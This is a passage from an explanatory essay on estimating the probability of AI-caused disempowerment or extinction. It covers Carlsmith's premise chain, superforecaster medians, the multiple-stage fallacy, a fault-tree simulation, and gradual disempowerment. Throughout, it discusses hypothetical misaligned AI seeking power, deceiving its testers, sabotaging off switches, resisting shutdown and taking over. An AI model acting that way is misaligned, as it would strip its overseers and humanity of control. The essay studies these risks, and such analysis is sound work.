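The extra 24 percentage points include risks from AI systems with partly wrong values, dictators with obedient AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. So 44% is his probability of existential catastrophe in the broad sense, and his P(disempowerment) is between 20% and 44%. Readers who know only his P(doom) of 20% could underestimate by a factor of two how likely he thinks such a catastrophe is. A speaker can avoid this confusion by saying "extinction", as Hubinger in effect did. The ambiguity is a good reason to stop saying "doom", but it doesn't settle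 which term should replace it.

### The case for estimating extinction

Extinction is much easier to recognise than disempowerment. It hasn't happened if anyone survives, so a forecaster doesn't need thresholds or imaginary judges. But the definition still has to address some unusual cases. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone else without their informed consent, but not if they willingly move their minds onto computers. He also excludes cases where humanity makes an informed decision to come to an end. A forecaster who expects superintelligence has to take a position on these cases, however exotic they sound.

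A bigger problem is that many people do not consider disempowerment a disaster. Nesov observes that plenty of people already feel both disempowered and all right. In a poll on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, 21 respondents chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options ran from mass suffering and extinction, through an AI that takes control without bloodshed while human welfare rises quickly, to a world in which everyone gets much richer but less equal. About 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. One participant put the chance of disempowerment without mass death at 60% if people build general AI, and the chance of mass death much lower, so that participant's P(doom) depends almost entirely on whether disempowerment counts as doom.

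Twenty-one volunteers cannot represent even the forum, let alone the public, but the group is still informative because people who worry about AI as a hobby or a profession might be expected to mind losing control more than most. MacAskill takes disempowerment very seriously, yet he thinks that in most such scenarios people in general would "feel pretty fine with it". Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it, but only a 20% chance that it would also look like utopia to people today. Some of the difference comes from futures in which very effective entertainment has replaced important parts of human life.

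People can estimate the probability of AI rule whether or not they would mind living under it, but they publish these estimates mostly to get others to act. A warning of a 60% chance will achieve little if the audience does not mind the outcome. Some of the audience may also be picturing a milder outcome than the speaker is. Nesov's demanding standard for a good future requires that people who want to can become as capable as the AI systems, with no permanent limit on how much they matter. By that standard, rich and healthy people who run their own affairs on Earth are still disempowered if AI systems never let them develop past some limit. Most people would need some persuading to call that a catastrophe.

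*Levels of Doom* defends the arguments for disempowerment, but it also advises people who campaign against AI killing everyone to keep their cause about killing, which Nesov calls "a good fence to maintain". The concern is what philosophers call a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker cares about a bold claim but retreats to a safer one under pressure. A campaigner who fears extinction may retreat to saying that AI threatens "disempowerment or worse", because that is easier to defend. Almost everyone opposes human extinction, but listeners who don't mind disempowerment may then decide that the whole worry is about something tolerable.

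Nesov finds the same habit among people who want AI to succeed humanity. They may talk in public about abundance and stability while privately considering some risk of extinction acceptable. Nesov's two pieces of advice seem compatible, since one is about reasoning and the other about persuasion. An objection to extinction should not count as an objection to disempowerment, but a movement can still unite against extinction, which nobody wants.

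A broad category also makes it easy to exaggerate the risk of extinction. An editor who put Christiano's 2023 figure of 46% under a headline about human extinction would have more than doubled his probability that most people would die. A company that wanted to reassure investors could just as easily understate the risk by quoting Shlegeris's 9% and leaving out his 35%. Estimating only extinction prevents this kind of exaggeration but encourages selective quotation of the lower number.

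### Reporting both numbers

A forecaster who gives both probabilities, with matching horizons, also shows how deadly they expect a loss of control to be. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his P(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which implies at least a 75% chance of extinction if any kind of doom occurs. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, and Christiano's numbers imply about 50% even for the milder outcome in which most people die. Buterin has a lower P(doom) than Christiano but is more pessimistic about what happens after a loss of control, so the two should probably be arguing about whether AI systems would spare anyone.

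Greenblatt thinks that learning whether extinction after an AI takeover is 10% or 90% likely shouldn't change most people's actions much, since the takeover is worth preventing either way. Christiano commented under his 2023 post that the difference between takeover and extinction mattered but had little effect on his own priorities. Hutchinson thinks the choice of outcome matters more, because someone focused on extinction would put more effort into preventing engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, and less into stopping a few people from using AI to seize power.

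Giving two numbers can also confuse readers. Someone who sees 35% and 9% may add them to get 44%, although the 35% already includes the 9%. Wording such as "35%, including 9% for extinction" prevents that mistake, but in Shlegeris's case it would hide that one figure covers ten years and the other up to three centuries more. Reporters may also print only one of the numbers. A forecaster who finds disempowerment too vague to pair with extinction could use a more concrete outcome, such as AI capturing humanity's available resources, which *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) lists alongside human extinction.

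Reporting both numbers still leaves out mass death short of extinction. Greenblatt estimates that takeovers that humanity survives kill about 35% of people on average, or nearly three billion. Those outcomes count as survival without control, as do those in which everyone lives comfortably in Yampolskiy's zoo. Linch, another contributor to Hutchinson's thread, finds a death rate near 35% implausible and expects a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. If Linch is right, "survival" includes both takeovers in which almost everyone lives and takeovers that leave at most about 400 million people alive. A forecaster can distinguish the two by also estimating the probability that most people die, as Christiano did in 2023.

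## Building an estimate from a chain of steps

Greenblatt reached his 25% by splitting a question into smaller ones and multiplying the answers. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had already used this method on the larger question of whether AI systems will disempower humanity at all. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he described one route to an existential catastrophe (extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He divided the route into six premises and gave a credence for each.

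### Six premises and their product

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. In plain words, the premises and credences are:

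1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
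5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40% for the fifth premise is therefore the probability Carlsmith would give to disempowerment in a world where misaligned AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. His overall probability of disempowerment is much lower.

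The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The first two premises together have a probability of 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. Including the third lowers it to 21%, and including the fourth lowers it to 13.5%. The fifth gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 0.054,

and multiplying by the last 0.95 gives about 0.051. The first figure, 5.4%, is a probability of disempowerment, though only by misaligned AI systems that seize power by 2070. The sixth premise turns it into a 5.1% probability of existential catastrophe. That last step depends mostly on values, because someone who expected the AI systems to build a wonderful civilisation might accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

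The product also rises if a reader takes some of the steps as given. Assuming that developers will be able to build APS systems by 2070 removes the first factor and raises the probability of catastrophe to about 8%. Also assuming strong incentives to build them raises it to about 10%.

Carlsmith was least sure about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems for behaviour they can measure and do not directly choose the systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit both its abilities and those situations. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system was hiding them.

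On the fifth premise, he thought people might still recover after a trillion-dollar disaster. Governments could ban certain systems or agree on international rules, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. Recovery would be harder if AI abilities were growing very quickly, or if safer systems were so much less useful that cautious companies fell behind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not give new credences for the premises. Raising the fifth from 40% to 80% would be enough on its own, but so would smaller increases in several premises. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person there.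 This compares him with his colleagues and does not show whether his own estimate had changed.

### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to survey superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, on the premises. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and made final revisions in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each running total in the table is the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

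| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running total | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

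The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. After four premises they nearly agreed with him, since he put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 13.5% and their medians imply about 10%. They disagreed much more about whether such a disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, which he gave a 40% chance and they gave 5%. Studying how far people could contain AI systems that were already doing enormous damage would therefore help settle who is right, but arguing about whether such systems will exist would do little.

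The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith about the sixth premise, giving only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment by AI would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a philosophical question and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. An estimate of disempowerment alone can stop at the fifth premise.

When the superforecasters estimated the probability of catastrophe directly, their median was 1%, about five times the 0.2% found by multiplying their median answers to the six questions. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the product of the six medians need not equal the median answer about all six together. But people may also give lower numbers when they work through a list. The choice of method also affects the estimate for disempowerment. If disempowerment has a 40% chance of being catastrophic, a 1% probability of catastrophe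 implies a 2.5% probability of disempowerment, while a 0.2% probability implies 0.5%.

The superforecasters estimated a higher risk over a longer horizon. They gave a 40% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if so, out-of-control systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Their answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200.

Carlsmith became a little less confident in his own view. He conceded that higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, so to be consistent, he should be less worried given their lower ones. He didn't lower his confidence further because their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does.

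### Fewer premises, and ways to survive

Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100 has four substantive premises: humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it, someone will build such AI, at least one of these systems will be misaligned, and at least one misaligned system will try to take control. A fifth premise, that the attempt will succeed by 2100, is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried.

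Dung gives no probabilities for the premises but invites readers to supply their own. If each of the four has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 41%. At 90% each, it is 66%.

The inputs are high partly because Dung's argument needs only one system to go wrong. If dozens of companies and governments can build such AI, every one of them has to align it, perhaps at the first attempt. Dung also expects a very wide range of goals to give a system some reason to disempower people, who might otherwise switch it off or use resources that would help it achieve its goals. This step is the most directly open to Bales's objection that a system with a small, short-term job has little need to run the world.

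Dung's strict definition of "capable" can mislead readers who assign their own probabilities to the premises. Carlsmith has a separate step for whether people can contain the systems, but Dung has none, so readers have to account for successful resistance by lowering the probability of the first premise. In ordinary speech, a chess player who beats a rival half the time is capable of beating them. A reader who thinks of AI in this way will give the first premise too high a probability and never allow for the attempts that fail. Much of the resistance could come from other AI systems that remain loyal to people. Dung accepts that they might stop a misaligned system but thinks this would require several optimistic assumptions to all be true.

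Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Under alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
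- Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Any one of the four ways of surviving is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. The paper compares this to flipping up to four biased coins in turn, where a single head saves everyone. To get the probability of destruction, a reader estimates how likely each way is to fail, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four probabilities.

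The first five rows of the next table show the estimates of imaginary forecasters from Cappelen and colleagues. The last row is a rough translation of Carlsmith's 2021 credences into the same form. It treats his first three premises as the failure of the first three safeguards and combines his fourth and fifth into the failure of oversight. Each safeguard's percentage is the chance that it works if the ones before it have failed.

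| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Carlsmith, translated | 35% | 20% | 60% | 74% | 5% (disempowered) |

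The pessimist's probability that each safeguard will fail is nine times the strong optimist's, so across four safeguards the pessimist's probability that humanity will be destroyed is 6,561 times as high. The paper also gives a range of about 24% to 81% for a hesitant pessimist, who thinks each safeguard has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. The 24% seems to be a mistake, since multiplying four 75% chances of failure gives about 32%.

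The results in this table are not quite probabilities of disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI systems rule and leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. This narrower definition should make their estimates lower than P(disempowerment), but the estimates also cover thousands of years, which should raise them. A technical plateau lasting until 2070 is much more plausible than one lasting until the year 5000, and even a very small annual chance that oversight fails becomes large over that time.

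The survival stories and Carlsmith's premises use the same arithmetic, because each failed safeguard is a step towards disaster. But people tend to put in different numbers. Someone who has read about the difficulties with each of four ways of surviving may give each a 20% chance of working. Each then has an 80% chance of failing, and the probability that all four fail, destroying humanity, is 41%. The same person might be equally sceptical of four steps in a story about disaster and give each of those 20%, which makes the probability of destruction 0.16%. Cappelen and colleagues chose their framing partly for this reason. They think people who dismiss the risk should have to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising stories about its destruction.

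A low estimate requires some confidence in the safeguards. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI will never exist can put the total risk at 5% or less only if they also think alignment or oversight would have at least a 75% chance of working if it did. But Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to survive, such as hostile AI systems holding one another in check. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would halve any of their estimates.

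### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps gives a lower answer each time someone adds a step, which leaves the method open to abuse. Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Carlsmith of committing it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares observed that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%. Six such steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided the question.

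Soares's example of the fallacy is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. One success does not prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly related, because a candidate popular enough to survive the first few was probably popular enough to survive the rest.

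Shared causes of this kind can change the result a great deal. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. In a careful world, each has a 30% chance. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world they live in should give any single step 60%, the average of the two. Multiplying six 60%s gives about 5%. But the correct probability that all six happen is

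(0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.27,

or 27%. The multiplication rule still works if the inputs are right. Once the first step has happened, the world is more likely to be careless, so the second step deserves 75% and the third 84%. By the sixth step the correct input is about 90%, and the product of the six is 27% again. The mistake is to imagine each later step from today's point of view, without first imagining how much one would have learned by then.

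Soares thinks this happened to the later premises. In his view, few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a world that reached the fourth premise would usually reach the fifth. He also doubted that people would respond well to a warning, arguing that governments still had not stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after the COVID-19 pandemic cost around $10 trillion. For Carlsmith's six premises he offered quick credences of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. For a shorter version with three premises, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought both results were too low, because he had probably not fully escaped the fallacy himself.

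Carlsmith replied to these comments, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, summarised some of Soares's answers for publication. Carlsmith agreed that the fourth and fifth premises might be more closely connected than his numbers implied, and said he had been considering a change. He was more hopeful than Soares about warnings. If an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he expected research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. Soares agreed that this disaster might be enough to prompt such a response, but thought an AI was unlikely to be just dangerous enough to cause it.

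He also pointed out that some claims require many separate things to happen. For a prediction that a person will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it makes sense to estimate the parts and multiply. In a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. He saw the skill as dividing a claim where it naturally divides. When one factor affects several steps, a forecaster can make it a separate step. His suggestions included very fast AI progress and a general failure of institutions to cope. But he saw little reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when APS systems arrive, so he considered some of the premises fairly independent.

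One way to test for the fallacy is to shorten the list. Carlsmith's shorter version has three premises: APS systems will be feasible (65%), aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and misaligned ones will disempower people to the point of existential catastrophe (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. If his result depended mainly on the number of steps, halving that number should have changed it more. But he had already thought in terms of the six premises for a long time and was trying to make his numbers consistent, so the agreement is only weak evidence against the fallacy.

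He also restated the premises as reasons for thinking that humanity will be fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replied that this did not address his criticism, because the restated argument needs only one of several good things to happen, so adding more of them makes humanity look safer. Soares suggested a list of things that might all be necessary for survival: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He did not endorse those numbers, but he thought anyone who uses a chain of steps towards disaster should try to reconcile it with a chain of steps towards survival.

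Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that humanity would need all three. If humanity were certain to survive with all three and had a 30% chance of surviving without the full set, its overall chance of survival would be about 46%, double the original answer. A list of requirements for survival can therefore exaggerate the danger, just as a list of requirements for disaster can understate it, because the outcome may not depend on every item listed.

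The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of their estimates for the steps, which is probably the best available evidence that listing steps lowers people's estimates. It doesn't show which number was more accurate. Someone making an estimate can do the same check in a few minutes by writing down an overall probability before starting on the steps. If it differs from the product, they can look for the step where they stopped assuming the earlier ones had happened.

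### Missing routes and small changes

Even a consistent chain covers only the routes to catastrophe that satisfy every premise. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound because misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. A developer might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or release one by accident. Systems that don't meet his definition of APS might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Dung's premises leave out people who deliberately release an AI to disempower everyone, and neither argument covers a gradual loss of influence without a seizure of power.

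These omissions matter most when the main estimate is small. Suppose the chain gives a 5.4% probability of disempowerment, and a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that humanity loses control in some other way if the chain breaks. The total is then

0.054 + 0.946 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10,

almost twice the original. Soares put some additional probability, on top of his 77%, on surprising cases outside the premises. Carlsmith didn't think they made up anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. He regarded most of his premises as parts of almost any story in which AI takes over, so there was less room outside them than the formal structure suggests.

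The product also reacts strongly to small changes in the inputs, particularly when they all move in the same direction. If every step has the same probability given the ones before it, the results are:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| 80% | 51% | 41% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 53% |

Someone who is 90% sure of each of six premises in an argument for disaster should give the conclusion a probability of only 53%. A reader can therefore find every step persuasive and still have good reason to think disaster about as likely as not. A more hesitant reader who gives each step 50% should put the conclusion at just 1.6%.

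Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five credences would raise his probability of catastrophe from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten would lower it to 1.8%. Few people know their own opinions on such questions to within ten points. When Carlsmith tried low and high values he considered plausible, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The decimal place in "5.1%" only helps to show how the multiplication works.

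The individual steps are more useful than the total because they show where people disagree. Overall estimates of 5% and 70%, for example, show only that two people disagree. By comparing steps, Carlsmith and Soares could see that much of their disagreement was about how difficult alignment would be and whether a disaster could stop short of disempowerment. Dung similarly hoped that critics would name the premise they rejected instead of dismissing the conclusion as speculative.

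### Simulating the uncertainty

A preprint from June 2026 replaces the single chain with a method engineers use for industrial accidents. It presents six threats that could lead to a loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070: runaway self-improvement, the accumulation of power and resources, deception, the locking in of bad values, sabotaged off switches, and malicious use. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it, such as safety tests or international rules. A threat causes a loss of control only if it arises and gets past all its barriers.

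For deception, the main inputs are a 20% chance that the threat arises, and failure rates of 60% for training systems to accept correction, 50% for monitoring them, and 45% for other alignment techniques:

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027.

That route contributes 2.7%. Doing the same for the other five routes and adding all six results gives 12.4%, assuming that no two routes can happen together. This part of the analysis is called a fault tree. Unlike the estimate from a single chain, its estimate can move either way, rising when someone thinks of another threat and falling when they think of another barrier.

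The preprint then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. The chance that deception arises, for example, ranges from 15% to 30% but is most often near 20%. After 1,000 rounds, the median probability of losing control was 12.8%, and nine in ten results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. Multiplying and adding the main inputs just once gives almost the same figure as the median, 12.4%.

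The inputs come from surveys, books, research papers and online discussions, but many are the preprint's own inferences from sources that give no such number. The failure rate for alignment techniques relies partly on Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise. The preprint also attributes to him a rate of about 65% for AI resisting shutdown, but his two 65% credences were about whether APS systems would be feasible and whether they would do a trillion dollars of damage. Some agreement with expert estimates was to be expected because the inputs were built partly from them, but the preprint treats that agreement as reassuring.

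Nuclear engineers can fill in a fault tree using records of how often valves and pumps have failed, but no comparable records exist for attempts to control superhuman AI. Running the simulation a million times would show more precisely what follows from the chosen ranges, but not whether those ranges are right. For example, it would not reveal if the true failure rate for monitoring were 90%.

The narrow range of results is also misleading because the simulation draws each input independently, so high values for some barriers and low values for others usually cancel out in part. But the inputs may well be wrong in the same direction. Setting every threat and barrier to the bottom of its range gives a total of about 4%, and setting them all to the top gives about 30%. Alignment techniques appear as a barrier to three different threats, and the simulation treats them as three unrelated safeguards.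 If they failed against deception, they would probably fail against the other two threats. Carlsmith noticed the same problem when he tried a rough simulation of his own, which narrowed his range of 1% to 40% somewhat but missed some of the ways the premises might be connected.

A simulation can at least show which guesses matter most. Moving all six starting probabilities from one end of their ranges to the other changed the preprint's result from 8.2% to 17.9%, while doing the same for alignment techniques changed it only from 11.5% to 14.1%. A reader who doubts the total can therefore examine the starting probabilities first.

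The 12.8% also describes a milder outcome than Carlsmith's 5.4%. In the preprint, people can lose control and then recover, and a second set of barriers determines how bad the outcome is. Its main inputs imply that a loss of control leads to human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction about 23% of the time, and to a permanent lock-in of non-human values 39% of the time. Multiplying these by 12.8% gives overall probabilities of about 3% and 5%. The preprint does not give the overlap between them, so the probability of at least one is between 5% and 8%.

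## Adding the ways control could be lost without a takeover

Carlsmith's and Dung's arguments both end with AI systems seizing power. Humanity could also lose control while AI systems do roughly what people ask of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* introduced the idea to a general audience in October 2026.

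Economies and governments often treat people badly, but over the past few centuries they have helped most people become richer and live longer. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work and think for them. If AI can do the work and the thinking, institutions will no longer need people for either, and the influence people have through voting and buying may turn out to have depended on that need.

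### When institutions no longer need people

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described how the process might go.

Companies pay people because they need workers, so wages disappear once AI does the same work for less. Duvenaud expects this to feel good at first, since almost everything gets cheaper, and people might live in luxury for a long time while a machine economy grows around them. Problems start once that economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce again. A family with an acre of land would then be using sunlight and power that could run millions of digital minds, and others might come to see the family as selfish.

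Governments have needed people too. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said. In his view, Western states gave their citizens freedom and education largely because this made their countries richer and stronger in war. A state that gets its revenue and its soldiers from machines has less reason to provide either. People without jobs would live on payments from the state, and campaigning for bigger payments would be their main way to get ahead. A country can tolerate blocked roads when most of the protesters soon have to return to work. Duvenaud doubts that it could if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, so he expects even democracies to restrict protest. Politicians would still promise to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries would stop them from doing so.

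Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that stopped their followers from farming or defending themselves tended to disappear along with the followers. If machines do the farming and fighting, a society can adopt beliefs that are bad for people without becoming weaker. AI systems might also make most of what people read and watch, and increasingly produce culture for one another.

Losses in one area make losses in the others worse. Companies that no longer employ anyone may still have money to spend on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has good reason to listen. News and entertainment made by AI could persuade voters that the arrangement is normal, or even fair. Voters who still objected could not threaten to strike, because they would no longer have jobs.

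All of this could happen without a hostile AI. 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a hypothetical corporate board that rejects its AI's better strategy and sees the share price collapse. The first companies and politicians to rely on AI benefit, so their rivals copy them. Each decision to hand something over makes sense to the people making it. By the time they notice that the AI systems are pursuing sales or approval ratings instead of what people want, they may be unable to manage without those systems.

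### Combining the two routes

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI systems to seek power in unintended ways, and an AI that wins market share because its shareholders asked it to does not satisfy it. Gradual loss therefore needs a separate term:

P(disempowerment) = P(takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(gradual loss | no takeover)

Both "takeover" and "gradual loss" here mean permanent loss of control by the same date. If takeover has a 10% probability, and gradual loss has a 20% probability given no takeover, the total is

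0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28,

or 28%. Simply adding 10% and 20% gives 30%, which is slightly too high because the 20% applies only to the 90% of cases without a takeover.

Both routes can also occur in the same future. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually give up a good deal of influence, and then either alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. If a takeover happens, that future counts towards the first term, even if the gradual losses made the takeover possible. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly divide existential outcomes into those with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those without, and point out that the two groups do not overlap even when their causes interact.

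Some forecasters may instead use 20% to mean the chance that gradual loss happens at all, whether or not a takeover follows. Adding the two probabilities then counts the overlap twice, so it has to be subtracted once. If half of the takeovers follow a gradual loss that was already permanent, the total is 10% + 20% − 5%, or 25%.

A 20% chance of gradual loss would raise Carlsmith's 5.4% estimate to 24%, but a 40% estimate only to 52%. The total would change most for people who think a takeover is unlikely, and they may be the least inclined to look for other ways control could be lost.

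The 20% applies to a world where no takeover has happened, and a forecaster has to imagine that world before choosing a number. Alignment has probably gone fairly well there, and people have capable AI advisers that mostly tell them the truth. That might help people notice that they are losing influence, or it might make them comfortable delegating even more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that this loss of influence would remain a problem in worlds that had survived the faster dangers, and he knows of no good solution to it.

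### Estimates from Duvenaud and Greenblatt

Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, though people might still exist in some form, such as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. Wiblin asked him to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual loss, but he gave only the total, so it cannot serve as the second term of the sum.

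The figure also depends heavily on his values. If he thought it good for competition to fill the future with flourishing beings that replaced humanity, he would put doom at only 5–10%, mainly for the risk that some stable ruling power gets values wrong. The difference of at least 60 percentage points seems to come from futures in which something more competitive has replaced people. Humanity has lost control in those futures whatever anyone thinks of its replacements, so his P(disempowerment) is probably at least 60%. Someone with different values could share that prediction.

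Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths after a takeover appeared earlier, puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. If that does not happen, he does not expect people to lose power to AI systems, unless they deliberately appoint AI successors. He accepts that it could happen but considers it too unlikely to change what he tells people about the risk. He gives no number. If "unlikely" means 5%, his total is

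0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43.

Greenblatt's figure for gradual disempowerment is small partly because he defines takeover broadly. His definition includes AI systems carefully planning to capture governments without violence, in ways that citizens would strongly object to if they understood. Other people might call that gradual disempowerment. Adding Carlsmith's takeover figure to Greenblatt's gradual figure could therefore leave out these nonviolent captures. Both figures should come from one person, or at least from people who draw the line between takeover and gradual disempowerment in the same place.

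A commenter who argued with Greenblatt online put extinction at 15–30% and permanent disempowerment at about 90% of the remaining probability, which totals more than 90%. But the commenter counted people as disempowered unless individuals ended up with at least the resources of whole stars, so even comfortable, self-governing people on Earth would qualify. Another commenter gave about 40% for gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy combined, and about 10% for a direct takeover. The 40% can't be added to the sum either, because it includes rule by a few humans, which the definition used here excludes.

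### Would the owners lose control too?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, accepts that human wages would disappear. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that people would still own the AI systems. If the systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital. If they earned wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to make more AI workers. Governments could tax any wages above that cost. People with money would also decide which books and films succeed, even if AI made them all.

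Duvenaud answers with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power similarly ended up as figureheads. He admits he has no decisive story for why people could not collect a small rent forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. The analogies are also weaker than they look, because the industrialists and parliaments who gained at the expense of lords and kings had interests of their own, which obedient AI systems would not. Still, the kings' case shows that owning everything on paper protects someone only while the people or machines that enforce the law have some reason to respect the owner's claim.

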